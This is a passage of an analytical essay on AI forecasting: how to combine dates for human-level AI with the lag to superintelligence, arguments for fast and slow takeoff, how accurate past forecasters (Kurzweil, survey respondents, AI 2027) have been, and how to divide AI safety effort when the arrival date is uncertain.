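It is tempting to take ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, add 24 years and announce superintelligence for 2071. As the Metaculus forecasts showed, medians can't simply be added. The correct method uses the whole spread of both estimates. If H is the year human-level AI arrives, L is the lag in years, and S is the year superintelligence arrives, then

P(S ≤ T) = Σ P(H = t) · P(L ≤ T − t),

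where the sum covers every year t up to T. For each year in which human-level AI might arrive, multiply the chance of that year by the chance that the lag is short enough to fit into the time left before T, and add up the results.

Here is an invented forecast. Human-level AI arrives in 2030, 2040 or 2060, with chances of 25%, 35% and 40%. The lag is 2, 20 or 40 years, with chances of 10%, 65% and 25%. The cells show when superintelligence arrives in each combination, and how likely the combination is:

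| Human-level AI | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 20 years | Lag of 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 2032 (2.5%) | 2050 (16.25%) | 2070 (6.25%) |
| 2040 | 2042 (3.5%) | 2060 (22.75%) | 2080 (8.75%) |
| 2060 | 2062 (4%) | 2080 (26%) | 2100 (10%) |

The median date for human-level AI is 2040 and the median lag is 20 years, which add up to 2060. But the chance of superintelligence by 2060 is only

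0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0 = 45%.

The probability of superintelligence is 49% by 2062 and doesn't pass 50% until 2070, so the median is 2070, ten years later than the simple sum.

The formula assumes that H and L are independent, meaning that knowing the date of human-level AI would not help a forecaster predict the lag. This is doubtful, because if AI turns out to be good at AI research, that should both bring human-level AI forward and shorten the lag. The AI Futures Project's simulations show the link. Doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which AI fully automated coding in 2027.

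Kokotajlo isn't sure that the link runs in this direction. If human-level AI comes late, superintelligence could follow soon after, because companies will have built up enormous amounts of computing power by then, and whatever method finally works could use it to improve extremely fast.

The invented forecast shows how much this matters. Keep the same chances for H and for L, but pair early dates with short lags as closely as those chances allow, or do the reverse:

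| How the two are linked | Superintelligence by 2035 | By 2050 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early date, short lag | 10% | 25% | 2060 |
| Independent | 2.5% | 22% | 2070 |
| Early date, long lag | 0% | 0% | 2070 |

The median moves by at most ten years, but the chance of a very early arrival either quadruples or disappears. If the lag depends on when human-level AI arrives, the correct formula uses the probability of each lag given that human-level AI arrived in year t.

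Superintelligence may even arrive before HLMI as ESPAI defines it, since a superintelligence that couldn't lay bricks cheaply wouldn't qualify. People who add a lag to ESPAI's date probably don't realize they are ruling this out.

### The case for months

The best-known forecast of a very short gap is the one behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027. This is an AI as good as a company's best programmer at the coding part of AI research, but thirty times faster, and cheap enough to run thirty copies for every human researcher. They then ask how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without any help from AI or bigger training runs, and how much AI would speed them up:

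| Milestone | Years of unaided human work from the previous one | Speed of software progress once reached | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | (starting point) | 5 times | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4, or none at all (15% chance) | 25 times | July 2027 |
| AI vastly better than people at AI research | 19 | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 95 | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

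Work that would take humans 19 years takes nine months at 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. In the simulation, the speed rises during this step, which takes about four months. Altogether, the forecast fits about 118 years of human research into 13 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did allow for bottlenecks. They estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but AI research as a whole only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. The time remaining after that depends on how much faster research becomes. If progress stayed at five times human speed, the same 118 years would take about 24 years, and at 25 times they would take nearly five.

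The forecast acknowledges that most of its numbers are guesses, and it rules out very little. The "one year" that people quote is its middle estimate. Its 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and its range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Their later estimates are a little slower. In late 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow in less than three. By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put their medians for the same gap at about two years and one year respectively. These medians are shorter than the 26 years in the table of doublings mainly because the new model also includes growth in computing power. They also count from an earlier point than the surveys do.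 If AI matches people at everything only some time after it automates coding, the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is even shorter.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Progress would speed up if this workforce grew fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, and fade if it didn't. They express that balance as a number r, where a value above 1 means progress speeds up. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r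 between 1.2 and 1.9.

If r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth would take five weeks. Both conditions are very uncertain, and Chan and colleagues spend much of the paper on possible obstacles.

### The case for decades

Two kinds of bottleneck could delay superintelligence until decades after human-level AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, slow AI research. Others, such as the time it takes to build a factory, slow everything AI might do in the wider world. If both are severe, AI would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy (including chip factories), and use the extra chips to get a little smarter again, repeating this cycle for decades before reaching superintelligence.

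Computing power is probably the most important limit on the research itself. Even a million automated researchers would have to test their ideas on the same shared computers. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, but a technique that works in a small model sometimes fails in a big one.

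Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a machine that knows more than they do. In mathematics and programming, AI gets around this by making its own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed, which works because a computer can check a proof or a program quickly. In biology, the check may be an experiment that takes months and gives an unclear answer. An AI could therefore be far ahead of everyone in mathematics and AI research for years before it became superintelligent in medicine.

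Then there is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. His example comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling also makes the AI work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and the total approaches infinity before four years are up. Real rounds have a minimum length. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and with any fixed minimum the curve can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each round. (Kurzweil himself expected something milder than infinite growth. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.)

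Still, a minimum time per doubling would not by itself stretch the gap to decades unless it were years long, as it is when every improvement needs a new generation of chips. Ten of Solomonoff's doublings take almost four years with no minimum, five and a quarter years with a minimum of three months, and eleven years with a minimum of a year.

That is why manufacturing matters so much to sceptics. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026), the programmer George Hotz, points out that a chip takes three months to make with little human involvement, so smarter designers wouldn't speed this up. His company, comma, makes a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. He is right about chips, and about the wrong parts and faulty deliveries that manufacturers face. But a software-driven explosion needs no new chips, so his objection would settle the question only if software improvements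 ran out early.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks they would. In September, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that progress at the current pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. His calculation is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' estimate of an r between 1.2 and 1.9. One possible reason is that their estimate assumes AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, whereas Naam relies on measurements from today's companies. Both sides say they need better data.

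Even if Naam is right, the gap need not be decades long, because he expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology. Noah Smith, the blogger who published the essay, says he is agnostic about the explosion but thinks AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without it.

### Patel's replies to the sceptics

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics. AI systems went from failing high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. He argues that AI research should suit such systems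 even better, because companies care whether a method works and don't much mind if nobody can explain why.

Readers objected, and Patel (2026) replied eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, wrote that he saw nothing of the kind there. Patel largely agrees about present systems, which he considers worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace his video editor. Yet it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and he expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

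Making a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-6 (2026) in a single year would probably require software to improve more than six times as fast as usual. Astral Codex Ten attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. If computing power supplied the other half and keeps growing at its usual rate, software would have to improve eleven times as fast as usual, by the arithmetic Cotra used for Anthropic.

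Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat on. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that improvements tend to spread, as the transformer did. Its inventors built it for translation, and it now underlies language models. Patel's measures are good for tracking general progress, but they don't give a machine a way to practise medicine or run a company, where the goals are vague.

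His reply about data rests on a study he commissioned, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in anything else, so an AI that could replace them could do it too. This reply is strong for the kind of progress the study measured but weaker for the last stretch to superintelligence, because filtering text cannot give a model knowledge that nobody has discovered yet.

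Patel also uses "superintelligence" for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to Kurzweil's AGI than to Bostrom's definition. In his account, the year of compressed progress ends with systems that are as generally capable as people and "on track" to overtake them rapidly. His replies are therefore mostly about how quickly human-level AI would follow automated AI research. He says little about the next step, from matching the best experts to greatly exceeding them, except that he expects the same process to continue.

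## Whose forecasts have been accurate so far?

Over the past two years, the most accurate forecasts of AI progress have come from people who already expected it to be very fast. Most experts, superforecasters and members of the public expected too little. In earlier decades, leading researchers famously made the opposite mistake, promising human-level machines by dates that passed long ago. Kurzweil's record is better than theirs but much worse than he claims. The only superintelligence forecasts that can be judged so far are those that predicted it by a date that has already passed, and they were wrong.

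### The early optimists

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects these and many others, including a 1988 prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Like Kurzweil, Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power, and he expected humanlike machines by about 2010. Computers improved roughly as he expected, but they hadn't gained humanlike abilities by then.

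The site lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. The people who made them were probably not typical of their field either. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of 2014 notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that the answers to Michie's 1972 poll were spread fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. About two thirds of those computer scientists therefore expected to wait half a century or longer, which looks quite reasonable now. The notes also compare public statements with survey answers from similar groups. The survey dates are up to 23 years later, perhaps because people who expect a long wait rarely write books to say so.

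Good's miss is also less serious than the other two. He said "more probable than not", and a forecaster who gives events a 55% chance should expect 45% of them not to happen.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 in enough detail that people have checked it line by line. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%, and rated 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, notes that others, including Diamandis, often repeat the 86% figure.

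Independent scores are far lower. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers judge 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine who did so came from the forum LessWrong and a Reddit group on futurology, according to the method notes for *Assessing Kurzweil*, so they were hardly a hostile jury. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher still:

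| Who scored the 2009 predictions | Number of statements | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only a little of the gap. He rated 12 predictions "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, which he thought fair because each date in the book represented a decade. If those 12 are not counted as correct, his score is still 78%.

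Most of the gap probably comes from how Kurzweil reads his own predictions. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted this as correct because music players, cameras and phones are portable computers. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and he defended this by pointing out that most image sensors and tiny mechanical devices used them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie replied that such chips were still a niche product. Rennie also noted that Kurzweil complains about overly literal readings but relies on literal wording when it helps him. For example, Kurzweil counted displays that project images onto the eye as a success because a few existed and the prediction hadn't said they would be common.

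The score also depends on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the book in January 2010 and 147 in October, and his success rate fell by eight points. In one passage, he writes that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional. This appears as two statements in Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scores 50% on a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower his score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a volunteer may record four failures where Kurzweil would count one.

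Some of Kurzweil's misses were large. The New Atlantis cites a Forbes review that found most of the predictions wrong, and singles out the claim that better computers would have brought continued economic expansion by 2009, the year after the financial crisis. Some of his successes were also less original than they look. He gets a lot of credit for writing in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries and information services, but IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

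Still, a 42% score is respectable for ten-year predictions this specific, and Armstrong calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong also thinks Kurzweil did better than chance, but admits there is no good way to say what chance would have scored. One clear success was Kurzweil's prediction in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that this would happen within ten years.

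Kurzweil's longer-range predictions did worse. When volunteers assessed the same book's predictions for 2019, about half of their judgements were outright "false". A reader of Armstrong's post who looked at both sets thought Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better on software. If so, his 2029 date for human-level AI deserves more trust than his 2045 date for the Singularity, which requires tiny machines and brain implants as well as software.

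### When can anyone judge the 2029 prediction?

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 could come true at any time, but it can't fail until the end of that year. "By 2029" could also mean before the year begins, but Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) uses the later deadline, as do most people who quote the date. When Kurzweil defended his near misses in 2010, he treated a date as standing for a decade, which could stretch the 2029 deadline into the 2030s. That defence would be hard to use now, because he has said 2029 so often and so precisely.

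The bet with Kapor offers a more formal test. *Bet 1* (2002) records Kapor's prediction that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, which Kurzweil disputes. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leave the detailed procedures to a committee. According to the extract in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a session has at least three trials, and the judges vote after a set of interviews in each.

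In September 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass this test before 2030. Traders in a small Manifold market have put Kurzweil's chance of winning the bet at 60%. Unlike the Metaculus question, Manifold's requires the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to announce him as the winner. Even if a machine could pass, he wouldn't win unless someone organised the sessions and tested it properly.

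Kurzweil has been strict about this test, to his credit. When contest organisers announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he published a transcript of his own conversation with it and didn't claim the money. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Winning the bet would confirm his 1999 forecast, but it wouldn't show that AI had matched experts in thousands of fields, which is what he now usually means by AGI.

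### Researchers were right in 2016 and wrong in 2022

Some of the dates that ESPAI's respondents predicted for particular tasks have now passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the forecasts for the 32 tasks in the first two rounds as of 2023. The 2016 respondents had put six tasks too early and six too late, so they showed no bias in either direction. They had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

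Researchers answered the same questions six years later, in 2022, and their forecasts were very inaccurate. AI completed nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. A few had already happened when the survey went out. An AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

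Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. People who haven't thought much about a date may pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem. If they say "about six years" whenever someone asks, their answer will look prescient when given in 2016 but foolish when given in 2022. He found some support for this in the surveys. Over the six years between them, the typical expected date moved three years later, about half as much as it would have if people had always given the same number of years.

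The 2016 group's forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. The group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Nobody could mark that forecast wrong in 2023, and any early scoring has the same weakness, because a date that is much too late can't be proved wrong until the event happens.

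The largest miss was in mathematics. In another round of ESPAI in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize). Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven in September 2026, 28 years before that date. The researchers' answer was also almost exactly thirty years away when they gave it. Alexander, borrowing a joke known as Platt's law, says people choose thirty years when they have no real idea.

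### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, is also a LEAP panelist. In October 2026, he compared his own forecasts and other people's with what had happened since. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but were also too slow. The main figures are these:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
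| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
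| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the two tests, but both of his forecasts were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI beat that within about four months. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high.

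Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI began improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether that would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score keeps doubling in equal periods, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next period will guess too low. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

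Todd finds that company leaders have been the least wrong. Their forecasts were a little too optimistic, but anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, grades more strictly and reaches a very different result. The site picks the most prominent public predictions. It had resolved five by September, and four had failed. Three of the failures were predictions for 2025 by heads of AI companies: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

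The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so Amodei was wrong mainly about the date. Musk would be wrong even by Todd's rule, unless AI becomes smarter than every human very soon.

### The people who expected fast progress

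One group did see much of this coming. Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and a website called AI Digest, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They tended to be early in their careers, and half expected HLMI, including robotics, by 2030. Their median forecasts were mostly close:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
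| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

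These forecasters mostly didn't underestimate progress, at least on benchmarks, though Todd says "almost everyone" did. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of 2026.

Although the respondents were among the most optimistic people about AI, they underestimated the companies' revenue by a factor of almost two, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if they had tripled that, which was the top of the range of growth rates many of them had in mind, they would have forecast only $19 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

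*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace in their scenario. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so ten months of predicted progress was taking about fifteen. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75%.

The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

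In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence takes place during 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly mid-2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the 65% range was slightly too early because they expected growth in companies' computing power and staff to slow.

The *AI 2027* scenario moved a third too fast, but most other forecasts were further off. Todd notes that it put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion for September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. *AI 2027* described its authors' single most likely path, not their median forecast, so its pace is weak evidence of how good their probabilities were.

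### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over?

Epoch AI's data give little support to the idea that people who forecast the last two years well are also better at dating superintelligence. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about what those scores mean, as Lifland and Erdil do, so forecasting the scores correctly doesn't settle which of them is right.

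By the end of 2025, AI scored above the human experts on RE-Bench, but that is weak evidence that AI can do AI research. The test's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves enormous programs and many jobs at once. AI agents did far worse when Owen and Bye asked them to match a real research discovery.

The one success on the Ledger's list is a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2001, he guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He may have become a better forecaster between the two predictions, but nobody could have judged from either one how the other would turn out.

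The many recent misses are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all stem from one mistake. Performance in mathematics and programming rose quickly, as did time horizons, because the same models were improving. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would have been wrong about all three.

A group's error on a mathematics forecast doesn't show how wrong it is about everything else, so nobody can use that error to correct the longer forecasts. ESPAI's respondents expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and it took less than two, so their estimate was about seventeen times too long. Dividing the 2023 round's 24-year wait for HLMI by seventeen would have put HLMI in early 2025, when machines plainly couldn't do every task better than people.

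AI's effects outside the laboratory have not exceeded expectations in the same way. Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Epoch AI's respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Metaculus forecasters showed a similar split, according to an earlier analysis published on the website of the foundation Open Philanthropy but written in a personal capacity. They had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Revenue is the big exception. It has exceeded expectations, which at least shows that customers find AI worth paying for.

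Radiology is the standard example of the gap. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and the Ledger counts his prediction as a miss. But Hinton was predicting how well AI would read scans, and employment is a poor test of that. Forecasts of superintelligence are also claims about ability, so the lack of visible economic change is weaker evidence against an early date than it first appears.

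Todd and the AI Futures Project graded their own forecasts, as Kurzweil did. They could be less generous to themselves, because a score of 94% can't be reinterpreted the way "common" can. Both also published unflattering results, such as Todd's 7%. But they still had to make judgments. Todd's conclusion that nearly everyone was too slow suits someone who had argued for taking early dates seriously. Lifland and Kokotajlo had to decide which version of their time-horizon forecast to grade. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. For their overall figure, they reported 65% rather than the more flattering 84% they would have got from the median of the individual predictions, which they thought was a worse guide.

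## How should safety work be planned when the date is unknown?

Anyone planning AI safety work needs to estimate, for each period in which powerful AI might arrive, how likely it is to arrive then and how much the work would help if it did. A median date doesn't provide either estimate. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast, made by early 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but the forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. A planner who heard only "2030" would prepare for the next term and ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

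### Dividing the effort

The right amount of work for each period depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Making AI safe might take a hundred person-years or a hundred thousand. If each tenfold range is about equally likely to contain the amount needed, going from 100 person-years to 1,000 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of one more person-year is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total amount of work.

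A simple rule follows from this assumption, although Cotton-Barratt doesn't state it. Let p be the chance of arrival in a period, v the value of work aimed at that period if arrival does come then, and x the effort that goes into it. An extra hour adds p × v ÷ x. The best division makes this equal for every period, because otherwise moving an hour from one period to another would help. So

share of effort = p × v ÷ (the sum of p × v over all periods).

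Take two periods, "early" (before 2029) and "late" (everything after that). The table gives the share of effort that early arrival earns:

| Chance of early arrival | If work on both periods is equally valuable | If early-period work counts double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |

The two chances are close to those Erdil and Kokotajlo gave for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

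The rule applies to the whole field's effort, so one person can reasonably work on early arrival full time while another trains for a career that starts in 2032. The rule also assumes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of effort. If it grew with the square root instead, a 20% chance of early arrival would justify only 6% of the effort, because concentrating on the more likely case would do more good. Some work helps whenever AI arrives, so the field doesn't have to divide all of its effort.

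### Which disagreements change the plan?

Two forecasters who both see a 20% chance of arrival before 2029 should devote the same share of effort to preparing for it, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other 2070, and would disagree only about how to divide the rest. Forecasters who share a median of 2040 should plan quite differently if one gives early arrival a 5% chance and the other 25%.

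Even a large disagreement about the chance of early arrival can matter less than the debate suggests. Suppose the right chance is 50%, but the field plans for 20%. Under logarithmic returns, that mistake is equivalent to losing 20% of all its effort. Planning for 50% when 20% is right loses about 18%. If the field plans for 35%, midway between the two, it loses only about 5% either way. A funder who can't tell whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right can therefore get most of the benefit by planning for a chance in between. The loss is much larger if the field nearly ignores one of the possibilities. If the chance of early arrival is 20% and the field puts just 1% of its effort there, it loses the equivalent of 35% of all its effort.

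Disagreements about the milestone matter when they change the deadline for safety work. Ord measures the time until "transformative AI", by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had reached such a vague threshold. Ord's reply seems right for planning. He said that a precise milestone, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, makes forecasters worry about the last 1% of jobs, which has nothing to do with when safety work must be finished.

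The speed of takeoff also matters. If superintelligence follows human-level AI within months, nearly all the preparation has to be done before human-level AI arrives. If the gap is decades, human-level AI could do much of that work.

### The case for early arrival

Only people working today can prepare for an early arrival, but people who join the field later can still prepare for a late one. Suppose today's researchers can supply 100 units of effort, and people who join after 2029 will supply another 300 if there is still time. If early arrival has a 20% chance and work on either case is equally valuable, the rule assigns 80 of the 400 units to early arrival. Today's researchers have to supply all 80, so they should spend 80% of their time on a possibility they consider only 20% likely.

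Cotton-Barratt tried to measure this effect in 2015. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. The value of a little extra work on the soon case, divided by its value on the later case, is

When the arrival date is unknown, the expected value of today's safety work if superintelligence arrives soon, relative to its expected value if superintelligence arrives later, can be estimated by multiplying three ratios: the chance of early arrival divided by the chance of later arrival, the relevance of today's work to early arrival divided by its relevance to later arrival, and the total effort that later arrival will receive divided by the total effort that early arrival will receive.

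The middle term is included because people can see more clearly what would be useful in a world that resembles their own. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three terms, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians is about 3.3, which makes work on the soon case about three times as valuable as work on the other, even though the soon case was judged less than a quarter as likely.

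These were guesses by at most eight people, and they varied a lot. Replacing the 10 in the last term with the lowest estimate, 1.4, gives a ratio of about 0.5, which favours the later case. The inputs have also changed since. Many forecasters would now give arrival by 2035 a much higher chance than the 2015 median implied, but many more people now work on safety, which reduces the value of each extra person.

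A reply in the same forum discussion adds that short timelines are riskier, so there is more risk to remove. Its author gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in less than two and a half years and a 50% chance in less than five. The author expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes later, but in their experience, work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes sooner.

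In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research asked what safety work would consist of if AGI arrived early. He imagined a laboratory that expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow his plan, but won't accept "more than a 3-month delay". He argued that even people whose median estimates are later should consider such an early arrival at least 10% likely, so somebody needs to have a plan ready.

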